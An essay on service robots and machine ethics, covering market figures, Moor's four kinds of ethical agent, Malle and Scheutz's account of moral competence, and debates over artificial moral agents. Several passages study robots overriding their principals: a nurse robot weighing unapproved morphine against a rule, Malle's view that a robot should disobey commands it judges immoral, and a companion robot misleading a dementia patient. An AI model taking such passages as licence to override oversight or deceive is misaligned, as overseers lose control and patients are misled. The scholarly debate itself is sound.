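# Service robots designed to understand the moral consequences of their own behaviour

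## Service robots and the ethics of machines

A service robot does useful tasks for people outside industrial manufacturing, at home or at work. Examples include vacuum cleaners that steer themselves, carts that carry linen around hospitals, machines that guide visitors through public buildings, and the humanoids that several companies hope to sell to households. Service robots differ from the robot arms in a car factory mostly in the people around them. A factory arm works near trained staff, often behind a fence, while a service robot works among patients, children, shoppers and passers-by, many of whom never chose to deal with it. It can hurt these people physically, and it can wrong them in other ways. Since the mid-2000s, a small group of philosophers, psychologists and roboticists has debated whether the robot itself should be able to take these harms and wrongs into account.

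### What counts, and what is in use

The usual definition of a service robot, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), is a robot in personal or professional use that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". Personal tasks include cooking, cleaning, grooming, serving things and giving physical support, and professional tasks include inspection, surveillance and carrying people. A robot is a programmed mechanism that can move about or handle objects with some degree of autonomy. Autonomy is the ability to carry out intended tasks without human intervention, based on the machine's current state and sensing.

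A robot can therefore have more or less autonomy, but it must have some. ISO calls an arm that a person steers entirely from a distance a "robotic device", not a robot. It also classifies medical robots separately, so a surgical robot is not a service robot, but a robotic cart that brings clean sheets to the ward is. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry body that surveys sales every year, is less strict and includes both medical robots and teleoperated (remotely controlled) systems in its statistics.

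In 2025, the latest year with figures, suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics. Hospitality robots came second, most of them for guidance, information or telepresence (video calls through a mobile robot), and professional cleaning robots came third. Consumer robots were far more numerous, at almost 34.2 million units, up 37% on the year before, and were mainly domestic machines for the mass market. The typical service robot cleans floors or moves boxes. The federation bases its figures on a sample of 238 suppliers, does not scale them up to the whole industry, and strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's, but they are good enough for a sense of the market's size.

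Much of the moral argument is about more advanced robots, such as humanoids, which are still rare. The federation put 2025 sales of full-size humanoids, those taller than 140 centimetres, at about 7,000, and noted that most current applications are specialised and often need a human teleoperator. Sales have grown quickly since. Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Smart Analytics Global that makers shipped 16,500 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about 97% of them from Chinese companies. Most went to factories, research labs and education. Agility Robotics' Digit, the humanoid with the longest working record, moves plastic boxes in warehouses.

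Household robots are further behind. The American company 1X takes pre-orders for a household humanoid called NEO and promised the first deliveries for 2026. NEO is five foot six, has a soft body, moves slowly, runs for four hours on a charge and still needs help with the chores (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). 1X has started full production at a factory in Hayward, California, and planned to deliver to private customers by the end of the year (heise online, *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*). At the end of November, Modern Robotics still listed no confirmed customer delivery. Another American maker, Figure, was supplying its Figure 03 only to business partners. Tesla has begun producing its Optimus humanoid in California, and Elon Musk expects that customer shipments could be ready in 2027 (Owens, 2026,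 *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*).

Service robots' physical abilities are ahead of their judgement. NEO's hands have the touch sensing and force control needed to hold a wine glass without crushing it, but Vargas (2026) pointed out in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

### How such a robot works

A service robot works in a repeating cycle. It collects data from cameras, microphones, laser scanners that measure distance, touch sensors in its hands and gauges that report the angle of each joint. Software uses the data to estimate the situation, for example by mapping the flat, marking the robot's position and labelling anything that looks like a person. The planner, the part of the software that decides what to do next, then picks a step towards the task. In simpler robots, engineers write the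 planner's rules by hand, such as returning to the dock when the battery is low or going round an obstacle. In newer ones, the planner is increasingly a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a picture of a kitchen and a request to clear the table, it produces a list of steps: pick up the cup, take it to the sink, come back for the plate.

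The planner produces text, so another layer of software has to turn each step into motion. It finds a path for the hand that avoids the edge of the table, calculates how far each joint must turn, drives the motors, and corrects the movement many times a second as the sensors detect contact or slipping. In some recent systems, a single trained network instead turns pictures and an instruction directly into movement commands. In a robot with separate layers, the movement software can limit how hard the hand presses during any task, but it doesn't address whether the robot should be opening a particular drawer. Within the robot, only the planner, or something that can check and overrule it, could address that question.

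### Harm without injury

The obvious danger of a service robot is physical injury, such as when a heavy machine runs into someone or drops a pan of hot water. But a robot can also leave a person worse off without touching anyone, even when it does exactly what its owner asked.

One household robot can already expose its owner's private life to a stranger. When 1X's NEO meets a chore it cannot yet do, the owner can schedule a company employee to guide it remotely, according to The Robot Report's account of the launch. The employee then sees the house through the robot's sensors. 1X has promised zones that the robot will never enter and a way to blur people's faces. These measures are sensible, but they do not hide private documents, such as a letter from a clinic left open on the kitchen table.

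Suppose a hospital's robotic linen cart comes round a corner at three in the morning and encounters a patient lying on the floor. Its obstacle avoidance works perfectly, so it steers round him and delivers the sheets on time, though a porter who did the same would lose his job.

Suppose that a woman with dementia asks the companion robot in her care home when her husband, who died years ago, is coming. The developers tuned the robot to keep residents calm, so it answers "soon", and she puts on her coat and waits by the door. The robot can also wrong her by telling the truth, for example by announcing in front of her visitors that it is time to change her incontinence pad.

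Nothing broke in any of these cases. The designers should arguably have given the cart a fall detector and an alarm, which would have brought a nurse to the man on the floor. But such fixes only work for situations that somebody anticipated, and the two sides disagree in large part about how much designers can anticipate.

### Machine ethics and robot ethics

Two fields with similar names deal with these issues. Robot ethics is the study of how people should design, deploy and treat robots. Its questions include whether a care home may replace its night staff with machines, whether a remote operator should see a customer's bedroom, and who should pay when a robot cart knocks a visitor over. These questions are about what people should do, and they would arise even if every robot were a very simple machine.

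Machine ethics, also called machine morality, is the study of how to give machines the capacity to make moral decisions. The cart currently has only an instruction to avoid obstacles. In machine ethics, the question is what its software would have to represent, and how the planner would have to use that information, for the cart to stop beside the patient because he needs help. Someone who concludes that robots should never make moral decisions is doing robot ethics and rejecting the practical aim of machine ethics. But people who build a machine that makes moral decisions still face a question of robot ethics, because they have to justify building it, as they would any other design choice.

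An artificial moral agent is a machine that weighs moral considerations when choosing what to do, without a person's input at that moment. The term does not imply moral agency, which is the status of a being that can act rightly or wrongly and bear responsibility for it. Functional morality means behaving as a moral agent would, regardless of what, if anything, is going on inside. A robot could have a good deal of functional morality without moral agency, and most people who want to build artificial moral agents want only functional morality.

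### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In his 2006 article *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four kinds by the role ethics plays in what they do. Most of this literature still uses his classification.

An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose operation has ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example was the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved boys in Qatar's camel races. The robots had no ethics built into them, but they did a great deal of good. A robot vacuum cleaner also qualifies, since it spares an owner with arthritis some pain and may store a floor plan of her home that she would not want others to see. Nearly every machine that people use falls into this category.

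An *implicit ethical agent* is a machine designed to avoid certain bad outcomes without representing why they are bad. Moor's examples include cash machines, which must dispense the right amount, and autopilots. Among service robots, a clear example is a delivery cart that stops whenever its scanner detects something within half a metre. This makes people nearby safer, but the software contains only a distance and a command to stop. NEO's no-go zones similarly protect privacy with a line on a map.

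An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical considerations and uses them to work out what to do. Moor asked whether a computer could do ethics in the way that it can play chess, where the program represents the position and the legal moves and calculates a good one. If a robot brings a patient her tablets and she refuses them, it has to weigh her right to refuse against the harm that would follow from a missed dose, and then drop the matter, try again in an hour or call a nurse. It should probably drop the matter if the tablet is a mild painkiller, but probably not if it is a heart drug and she has already refused twice. The robot can handle such a case without an engineer having written it out in advance, as long as it can estimate what is at stake and has some way of comparing her right with the harm.

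A *full ethical agent* also makes explicit judgements, but it has the features that people ordinarily attribute to a competent adult: consciousness, free will, and intentionality (having thoughts that are about something). Any example of such a service robot has to be imaginary, such as a household carer that would deserve the family's resentment if it saw the old man fall and carried on ironing. Nobody has shown that any robot on sale is a full ethical agent. Moor did not expect argument or research to settle soon whether a machine could be one, and he advised the field to work on limited explicit agents in the meantime.

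The debate about service robots is mainly about the third kind, the explicit agent. Nobody denies that service robots have an ethical impact, and hardly anyone objects to a cart that stops for people. Full ethical agents enter the debate indirectly, because some critics hold that only they could really weigh a moral consideration, and that an explicit agent would merely imitate doing so.

Vision-language models have made it harder to distinguish implicit from explicit ethical agents. When Moor wrote, it was natural to picture programmers deliberately putting ethical categories into a machine. A vision-language model acquires a large moral vocabulary from its training text, and it can produce a decent paragraph on why one should not read other people's letters. That alone hardly makes the robot an explicit ethical agent. It comes closer if the reasons in that paragraph affect where the robot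 points its camera.

Writers on machine ethics disagree about whether a service robot should itself weigh what its actions do to people, or whether only its makers and operators should do so. Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva Smit argued in 2006 that autonomous systems must be able to take account of the harm they may do. The psychologist Bertram Malle later argued, partly with the roboticist Matthias Scheutz, that robots with social roles need moral competence, the set of capacities that people use to deal with moral matters. Their opponents think this work belongs to people, such as the engineers who set a robot's limits and the hospital managers who decide to do without a night porter. A hospital might well want both careful engineers and a robot that can recognise the harm it may do, but the two positions conflict when something unforeseen happens and no person is there to decide.

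## What moral competence means

In their account of moral competence, Malle and Scheutz define a competence as "a dispositional capacity to deal adequately with certain tasks". "Dispositional" means that someone can have the capacity without using it, as a nurse on her lunch break still knows how to set up a drip. The moral tasks include doing the right thing, noticing when someone has done wrong, working out how much blame they deserve, telling them so and listening to their excuses.

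Malle and Scheutz apply the idea to social robots, meaning any robots that collaborate with, look after or help people. A robot nurse is one example.

### From agency to competence

The earlier debate was mostly about whether a robot could have moral agency. Writers disagreed about what that required, and their proposed criteria included a body, consciousness, a soul and free will. Malle and Scheutz thought these criteria raised more questions than they answered, and they seem to be right. An engineer cannot test for a soul, and even if philosophers agreed that no robot is conscious, a hospital would still have to decide what its robot should do when a patient refuses her tablets.

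They asked instead what capacities ordinary people expect of one another in moral life, and how much of each a robot could have. A robot could have some of these capacities without others. For example, a security robot might recognise an assault and alert a guard without being able to decide on its own response. Capacities can also be partly developed, as they are in children, and different jobs require different ones. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle pointed out that an elder-care robot could be fully able to behave appropriately in a senior home but poorly equipped for a kindergarten, where it never has to work.

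Malle and Scheutz list what people expect, without claiming to determine what "true" moral competence is. The drawback of this approach is that people may be easy to please. A robot with a warm voice and good manners could win more trust than its judgement deserves. How serious this problem is depends on how demanding the list is.

*Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014) divided moral competence into four components. Malle and Scheutz later split one of them, making five: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral cognition and affect, moral decision making and action, and moral communication. Norms and vocabulary are prerequisites for the other three.

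Malle's hardest example for a service robot is a cancer patient who begs a robot nurse for more morphine when nobody can reach the supervising doctor to approve it. Too little morphine leaves her in agony, but too much can dangerously slow her breathing. Malle suggests this may be a genuine dilemma and does not say what the robot should do, but the case helps show what each element contributes.

### A system of norms

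A norm is a community's standard for what people may, must or must not do in a given setting. Adults know a huge number of them, and Malle speculates that they know more norms than words. Norms include concrete rules, such as not eating with one's fingers, broader principles, such as being polite to the elderly, and values, such as respect, that these rules and principles serve. The ranking of norms shifts with the setting, which people recognise from cues such as the room, the time of day, who is present and what they are doing.

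A robot would need to recognise the setting, recall the norms that apply, rank them for the situation and add new ones as it encounters them. Malle thinks programming all this in advance is pointless, because there are too many norms and they depend too much on context, so the robot would have to learn most of them. That would be hard, and Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) conceded in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that nobody had a solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms.

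The robot nurse needs at least three norms, which are to relieve pain, not to give morphine without approval, and to take the patient's wishes seriously. It also needs to represent how these norms relate to the values they serve. The approval rule exists largely to protect patients from overdoses, so it serves the patient's welfare, as does the norm to relieve pain. If the robot stored only the prohibition and not its purpose, it could not work out what would be lost by breaking it. The priority of the norms might also change on a hospice ward, where the patient has days to live and the staff put her comfort above most other things.

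### A moral vocabulary

People need words to teach norms, argue about them and respond when someone breaks them. Malle and Scheutz sort these words into three groups: words for norms and personal qualities ("fair", "obligation"), words for violations ("reckless", "thief", but also "knowingly"), and words for responses ("blame", "forgive"). A robot that understands these words can use them as a sign that something morally important is happening. It also needs to use some of them itself. Because the full vocabulary is large, Malle suggested starting a robot with a few prototypes and treating other words as approximations of them.

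*A Social-Conceptual Map of Moral Criticism* (Voiklis, Cusimano and Malle, 2014) shows a possible way to find the prototypes. The study used 28 common English verbs of moral criticism, such as "scold", "berate" and "denounce", each placed in the same sentence: "He [verbed] her for the bad thing she had done." The researchers recruited 300 fluent English speakers online and divided them into ten groups of 30. Each group rated all 28 verbs on one feature, using a seven-point scale. One group judged how intense the man's emotion was, another how socially acceptable his act was, and another whether it was more like a private thought or a public action. (Malle later gave the number of features as 12, but the original paper lists ten.) Because each participant rated only one feature, a correlation between two features could not simply reflect one person's theory that they belong together.

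The participants agreed closely on most features. The researchers then used principal components analysis, which reduces many correlated measurements to a few underlying dimensions. The first dimension, intensity, linked strong emotion with severe offences and with criticism that people found less acceptable. The second, engagement, was whether the critic confronted the offender openly or kept the criticism from her. The third consisted almost entirely of one feature, the offender's likelihood of improving. Together, the three accounted for 78% of the variation. Combining the first two gave four clusters of verbs.

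| | Openly, to the offender | Privately or in her absence |
|---|---|---|
| Intense | lash out, attack, berate | vilify, revile, slander |
| Mild | point the finger, accuse, criticise, blame | disapprove, find fault, object to |

Many of the 28 verbs fell near the middle and did not separate clearly. The sentence also left out the two people's relationship, which Voiklis and colleagues acknowledged might matter. It surely does, because a junior nurse scolding a surgeon is different from the reverse.

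Current vision-language models already have all 28 verbs in their vocabulary, so researchers no longer need to give a robot a word list. The two dimensions are still useful because a robot can choose a word of the wrong strength. For example, if the doctor is in the middle of an emergency operation, the robot nurse should not tell the patient that the doctor has abandoned her. The robot also has to understand moral speech that contains no moral words. When the patient says "You can't leave me like this", she is accusing as well as pleading, and a keyword list would miss the accusation.

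### Moral cognition and affect

Moral cognition is how people perceive and judge morally important events. People can judge an event very quickly. Someone who sees a body in the street registers at once that something bad has happened. Judging the person responsible takes more work. To blame someone, people consider whether he caused the event and whether he meant to. If he meant to, they look for his reasons, and if he didn't, they ask whether he could and should have prevented it.

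Malle and Scheutz give the example of Sharon, who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About three-quarters of people judge this intentional. Learning that she was homeless and needed a shirt would strengthen that judgement, while learning that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room would weaken it. A robot that makes such judgements has to pick out events from a continuous stream of sights and sounds and compare them with the relevant norms. To assign blame, it also has to reason about causes, other people's intentions and what would have happened if they had acted differently. Malle argues that a robot could do this without feelings, though others dispute this.

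The robot nurse must first recognise the patient's begging as evidence of serious pain, not just as a request it has already declined. Then it should consider why the doctor is not answering. It should judge a doctor who is in surgery differently from one who is ignoring her pager, and it may need to contact different people in each case.

It also has to notice what it does not know. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence differently, into identifying morally relevant features, weighting them, giving reasons for them, reaching a coherent judgement and recognising gaps in one's information. Malle and Scheutz mention the search for information both in judging a violation and in making a decision, but do not list it as a separate element. It deserves more prominence in the morphine case, because the right answer depends heavily on when the patient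 had her last dose and how well she is breathing.

AI models have become good at the part of this task that involves written descriptions. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether frontier models could write rubrics, or marking schemes, for moral analyses of cases. The models captured 83–89% of the considerations in rubrics written by people. Given a paragraph about the morphine case, such a model would probably list most of what matters. A robot on a ward, however, has to work out for itself that a camera image, a groan and an unanswered call belong to one moral problem. Kilov and colleagues made the related complaint that existing tests rely too much on ready-made scenarios with the moral features already highlighted.

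### Moral decision making and action

An agent can recognise that a norm is at stake and still fail to act on it. Malle and Scheutz note that young children can spot many violations but have trouble fitting norms into their own plans. A competent decision maker represents the problem, looks for relevant information, weighs values and probabilities, and chooses an action that it can revise if new information appears. In their view, this requires the ability to learn from blame but not metaphysical free will.

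A robot's norms therefore have to affect its planner. *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (Scheutz, Malle and Briggs, 2015) described a first attempt at such a system. It could detect some norm violations, consult a separate ethical reasoner when every available action would break a norm, and record its actions so that it could justify them later.

In the morphine case, a good nurse would look for other options before deciding whether to give the drug. She could call a second doctor, check whether the existing prescription allows an extra dose, or help the patient into a more comfortable position while she kept trying the phone. A robot that went straight to weighing pain against the rules would already have made a mistake. If none of these options worked, it would still have to choose between giving the drug and refusing it.

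In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz describes a simpler case. A robot looks after a largely immobile person at home who wakes in excruciating pain and asks for medication. The robot must consult a remote supervisor first, but the wireless connection is down. Scheutz stipulates that the drug would be harmless and that the robot knows this, so the rule is the only reason to withhold it. The case for giving the drug is therefore much stronger than in Malle's example, where the robot may have no way to rule out an overdose. Scheutz suggests that a human carer would probably consider how bad the pain was, whether she was willing to ignore strict orders, and whether she could justify doing so to the supervisor afterwards.

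### Moral communication

People regulate each other's behaviour by talking about it, as when they criticise, justify, make excuses or apologise. Malle and Scheutz regard this as the most important social function of morality. People expect someone who broke a norm on purpose to give a reason, such as "I gave her the dose because she was in agony and breathing normally", and someone who broke it by accident to give a cause, such as a faulty pump.

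To explain itself truthfully, a robot needs a record of its reasoning and a way to put it into words that people understand. Its tone also matters. Malle and Scheutz imagine a robot coldly announcing that a man deserves "a significant amount of blame" for hitting a child in the face. The judgement may be correct, but listeners expect some concern or outrage, and its absence could upset them. A robot must also know when to withhold criticism, since people will probably see it as low in status and may resent being told off by it.

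The robot nurse should tell the patient why it has not yet given her morphine, whom it is trying to reach, and what it can do for her in the meantime. Later, it should tell the doctor what it did and why. A nurse who withholds morphine and explains herself treats the patient better than one who withholds it and walks off, even though the patient gets the same amount of morphine.

### Safety, obedience, politeness and functional morality

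A robot can be safe without being morally competent. Malle calls safety features, such as the switch that turns off a hot iron, the simplest form of machine morality, and robots need them. But these features deal only with dangers that designers foresaw, and they can create new ones. Scheutz imagines a warehouse robot whose obstacle avoidance makes it stop suddenly as a worker dashes past, causing him to run into it.

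Adding more prohibitions does not solve the problem. Suppose the designers forbid the robot nurse to give unapproved drugs. It then does nothing while the patient suffers, so they forbid it to do nothing. Now every option may be forbidden, and the robot needs a way to tell which violation is least bad. Scheutz points out that the robot's ordinary measure of a good action may not help, because the action that best completes the task may not do the least harm.

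Obedience fails in a different way, because orders can conflict or be wrong. The patient tells the robot to give her morphine, while the hospital's rules require it to wait. The designers could make it always put the hospital first, but then it would also carry out the hospital's mistakes. Malle accepts that a robot with very limited moral reasoning should perhaps always obey, but thinks one that can recognise an immoral command should not.

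Politeness is part of moral competence because a community's norms include courtesy, but it is a small part. The companion robot was polite when it misled a woman with dementia by telling her that her dead husband would be back "soon".

Functional morality is closer to what Malle has in mind. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, expects that care systems will often have to regulate their own behaviour morally, and calls the capacities they need moral agency in a functional sense. Functional morality describes how a robot behaves, while moral competence consists of the capacities that produce that behaviour. A robot with a few fixed rules might behave faultlessly for a year on a quiet ward only because nothing unusual happened.

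Researchers who test language models make a similar distinction. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), drawing on work by Haas and colleagues, defines moral performance as producing acceptable answers and moral competence as being able to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. A model might imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. The distinction matters because no test can cover every situation a robot will meet. In a *Nature* paper summarised by UAB (the University of Alabama at Birmingham), May and his co-authors argued that proof of competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

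Malle asks for less than this. He is interested in what leads people to ascribe competence to a robot, and he thinks that a robot's caring actions will matter more than the internal structure that produces them. Still, his account places some requirements on that structure, because a robot can explain itself truthfully only if its explanation matches the process that led to the action. A much stronger definition limits moral competence to agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Current language models do not meet that definition, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. It includes much of what Malle set aside when he stopped asking about moral agency.

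### Schmiljun's objections

In *Robot Morality* (2017), the philosopher André Schmiljun criticised each element of Malle's framework. He took Malle to mean that a robot is morally competent only if it has all five elements. Malle had written in 2014 that a social robot should ideally have all five, but he and Scheutz later said explicitly that competence can be partial.

Some of Schmiljun's objections are easy to answer. He asked why a robot would need a human moral vocabulary when binary code is more precise. But binary code is a way of storing words and concepts, so it cannot replace them. He conceded that human language makes sense if the robot is meant to communicate as people do, and a robot nurse clearly is.

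Schmiljun also accused Malle of contradicting himself about decision making. He took Malle to believe that robots can act reasonably but to fear that they cannot pursue their own goals and respect the community's values at the same time. Schmiljun replied that robots already keep track of their batteries, routes and duties while coordinating with other robots. This reply misses Malle's point. In people, self-regulation serves largely to restrain selfish desires, and Malle thought that designers could avoid the problem by building robots without such desires. He could hold without contradiction that a robot can make choices and has no selfish desires to restrain.

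However, Malle was probably too optimistic about this. A robot with no desires of its own still has the goals its owner gave it, and these can conflict with the needs of people nearby. The linen cart that steers round a patient on the floor does so to complete its delivery, and it would need something very like self-regulation to stop instead.

Schmiljun's larger worry was that the five elements describe a person. A robot that makes its own decisions, knows its reasons and blames others has most of the features that philosophers associate with persons, and he concluded that we would have to accept a robot with all five elements as a person. One reply is that the list is incomplete. On Harry Frankfurt's account, which Schmiljun cites, a person can reflect on her own desires and identify with them, but the five elements don't require a robot to have desires of its own. *Artificial Persons*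 (2026) gives Schmiljun's worry more support by defending the view that the capacity to judge and act in the light of moral norms matters just as much in a being without sentience. But this capacity is only the first of two "moral powers" that John Rawls attributed to persons. Malle's list does not include the second, which is the capacity to form and pursue one's own idea of a good life.

The worry is harder to dismiss in practice, because a patient who has spent six weeks with a robot nurse may not separate moral competence from moral agency as philosophers can. Malle and Scheutz themselves predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, with some rights and obligations, if they perceive in it a system of norms and just one of the other elements of moral competence.

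In *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots*, Schmiljun (2019) agreed that robots need moral competence, but objected to treating it as a set of parts that designers can add or leave out. He preferred the theory of the psychologist Georg Lind, who defines moral competence as the ability to settle problems and conflicts by thinking and talking them through, using one's own moral principles, without force or deception. For Lind, competence is inseparable from moral orientation, the kind of principle a person prefers to act on. One person may mainly want to avoid injury to himself, another to uphold the law, and another to follow universal principles of justice. Competence is the ability to apply such an orientation consistently, and with suitable distinctions, in different situations.

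Malle's elements are harder to separate than this criticism suggests. Judgement, decision making and communication all depend on norms, so a designer cannot remove the norms and keep the rest. Some separation is still real, since the children described notice violations but cannot plan around them. Malle's system of norms, with its values at the top, also serves much the same purpose as Lind's orientation. Schmiljun acknowledged many parallels between the two accounts and thought they could be merged, though he also saw that a theory about humans might be difficult to transfer to robots.

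He was right that something is missing. Malle explains that the ranking of norms changes with the setting, but not which values should guide the changes. Two robot nurses could know the same norms and reason equally well, yet one could put the approval rule first and the other relieving the patient's pain. Malle answers that a robot should learn the norms of the community it serves. In a hospital, that community includes patients, doctors, relatives and lawyers, who may well disagree about the morphine.

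## Allen, Wallach and Smit's argument from harm

The question of whose norms a robot nurse should follow matters only if the robot should apply norms at all. The best-known argument that it should comes from Allen, Wallach and Smit's *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), a six-page article for an engineering magazine. Allen is a philosopher of cognitive science, Wallach lectured on bioethics at Yale, and Smit was a consultant with a doctorate in psychology.

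Allen, Wallach and Smit began with driverless trains, which were starting to appear in Paris and Copenhagen. In their example, an out-of-control train can take either of two tracks, one with five railway workers on it and the other with a child. Philosophers had argued about similar cases since 1967, usually with a person at the controls. Allen and colleagues asked whether the train's software should take the child into account. The trains of 2006 were "ethically oblivious" and could not do so.

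Allen, Wallach and Smit expected the benefits of autonomous machines to outweigh the drawbacks, and they dismissed the idea of robots enslaving humanity as science fiction. They worried about more ordinary wrongs, such as a search engine that collects legally private data without telling the user.

### The argument in four premises

The reasoning is spread over several pages. Put in order, it runs as follows.

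1. Service robots are leaving controlled industrial settings, where they met only trained workers, and coming into contact with everyone else.
2. These robots are so complex that their designers often cannot predict how they will act in a new situation.
3. A machine that causes harm in ignorance may be blameless, but its blamelessness does not protect the people it harms.
4. To minimise harm, an autonomous system "must be cognizant of possible harmful consequences" and choose its actions accordingly.

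Therefore, such robots need means of their own to judge whether an option is ethically acceptable.

The first premise, that robots are moving in among the public, was already true on a small scale in 2006. The article's examples were simple robot vacuum cleaners, hospital couriers, museum guides and Sony's robot dog AIBO, with household and elder-care robots in development. Industrial robots had already injured and killed people, who at least knew what they were working with. Nobody in the later debate denies the premise. But it does little by itself to show that robots need to understand the moral consequences of their behaviour, since ordinary safety features, such as a good bumper on a vacuum cleaner, can prevent some harms.

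The second premise rests on how companies build robots. Hundreds of engineers contribute to one machine, and different firms and teams supply its parts, so perhaps nobody fully understands how the finished system will respond to new inputs. Suppose one firm supplies a hospital cart's navigation and another supplies the software that assigns deliveries. Both work as specified, but when one of two lifts breaks down, the delivery software sends every cart to the other, and the queue blocks a patient on her way to surgery. Planners that use vision-language models support this premise better than anything available in 2006, because no engineer wrote the steps they produce.

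The third premise compares robots with toasters. Nobody blames a toaster for catching fire, though its designers may be at fault. Blaming the designers works fairly well for toasters, because a company that has to pay for fire damage will fit a better thermostat. It works less well when the designers could not have foreseen the harm. The third premise therefore depends on the second, because the machine's blamelessness is a special problem only if nobody else could have prevented what it did.

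The fourth premise turns a fact about what would protect people into a requirement on the machine. Allen and colleagues called the software they had in mind "ethical subroutines", a phrase borrowed from *Star Trek*. They wanted machines "capable of assessing the ethical acceptability of the options they face", but admitted that no program could work through all of an action's consequences, which are essentially limitless.

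The argument has two gaps. First, its premise is about harm, but its conclusion is about ethical acceptability, which covers more. A robot that only minimised harm might force a patient to take her tablets. The argument therefore needs a notion of harm broad enough to include violations of privacy and liberty, and the article lists both among the things an artificial moral agent should respect. Second, a hospital could minimise the harm done by robot carts by not buying any. Allen and colleagues set this option aside almost at once, writing that autonomous systems "are coming whether we like it or not".

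### What the argument does not claim

Allen and colleagues aimed only at functional morality and put off the questions of whether robots could be conscious, have free will or be genuine moral agents. They disagreed among themselves about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but they thought engineers could proceed either way. So showing that a robot cannot really care about anyone does not refute their argument.

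Allen, Wallach and Smit also wrote that if there turn out to be clear limits to developing or managing artificial moral agents, people should stop relying on autonomous systems and intervene more in the machines' decisions. Their article therefore already includes much of what their critics recommend, but as a fallback. The two sides mostly disagree about whether it should be the first choice.

The article left open whether a robot should hand over to a person whenever all its options might harm someone, and whether a robot that did so would be autonomous enough. A review of Wallach and Allen's later book *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews pointed out that "autonomous enough" could mean enough to do the job well or enough to meet the definition of an artificial moral agent. A hospital has reason to care only about whether the robot is autonomous enough to do its job well.

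Allen and colleagues mentioned two further benefits. Robots that can make moral decisions could work in places that would otherwise be too risky, and trying to build them would teach people about their own morality. The first benefit could easily backfire. If hospitals use many more robots in riskier jobs because the robots are more careful, the total harm could go up.

The second benefit is disputed. The robot ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, replied that programming ethical theories into machines reveals little about human morality, because emotion, evolution and irrelevant details of the situation shape people's judgements. The machine ethicists Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson say that their program MedEthEx extracted from experts' judgements a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before.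 This is a point in favour of the research, but it doesn't justify putting the resulting robot on a hospital ward, since people can learn the same thing in a laboratory.

### Are guards and sensors enough?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that the methods used to make other machines safe are enough for robots too. Lawnmowers have guards over their blades, lift doors have sensors that stop them closing on people, and ovens have lights that warn of a hot surface. Where such features are not enough, people restrict where they use the machine, for example by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that machine ethicists are the first people to propose making a dangerous machine safe by giving it moral reasoning. They add that calling a robot "moral" invites users to believe that it cares about them, which may help to sell it but deceives them.

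This objection directly challenges the fourth premise, and it succeeds within its limited scope. A lift door that reopens when it meets an arm prevents harm without being cognizant of anything.

In *Making Moral Machines*, the philosopher Paul Formosa and the computer scientist Malcolm Ryan answered that safety and moral agency are a false dichotomy. They gave three kinds of case in which safety is not enough. A robot may let harm happen by doing nothing, for example by never pushing anyone into a river but also never helping anyone out. It may have to choose between people, as a robotic triage nurse would if there were more patients than it could attend to. Or safety may conflict with another value, as when a patient refuses her medicine. They added that these cases call for an artificial moral agent only if passing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise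 inappropriate.

The philosopher Fabio Fossa offers a still clearer case in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), in which eight authors reply individually to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. A very weak but lucid patient decides to stop eating. Her care robot keeps feeding her, gently and without injuring her. Every safety feature has worked, yet many people would consider what the robot is doing a serious wrong.

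The business ethicists Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, tried to resolve all three of Formosa and Ryan's cases without artificial moral agents. In the river case, they suggest keeping people from getting between the robot and the water, or deploying a second robot for rescues. They say the other two cases arise only if people allow them to. Legislators could require that a person always make such decisions, just as they forbid the sale of guns to minors.

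The river answer is weak because it deals only with rivers. A fall detector and an alarm would help the patient whom the linen cart steers round, but not one who is sitting up and pulling out his drip, or one who has wandered into the stairwell. The hospital could program the cart to alert staff whenever it detects anything unusual, but nurses would soon ignore the constant alerts. To call them at the right moments, the cart needs some way to detect what is likely to harm someone, which is a small part of what Allen and colleagues asked for.

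Sison and Redín's legal answer is much better. It costs something, though, because somebody has to be available to make the decision.

A robot can also have both guards and moral reasoning. Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, describes an autonomous wheelchair with sensors that stop it before it hits anything. The chair gives weight to its user's independence, so it can let her take over the steering and speed when she is impatient, but it locks her out of the controls if she is about to hit someone. Safety always comes first, and the chair makes moral choices only among safe options. This is a sensible design for a wheelchair, since a collision is nearly always worse than a few seconds without control. It would be a bad design for the robot that feeds Fossa's patient, because that robot shouldn't put her physical welfare first.

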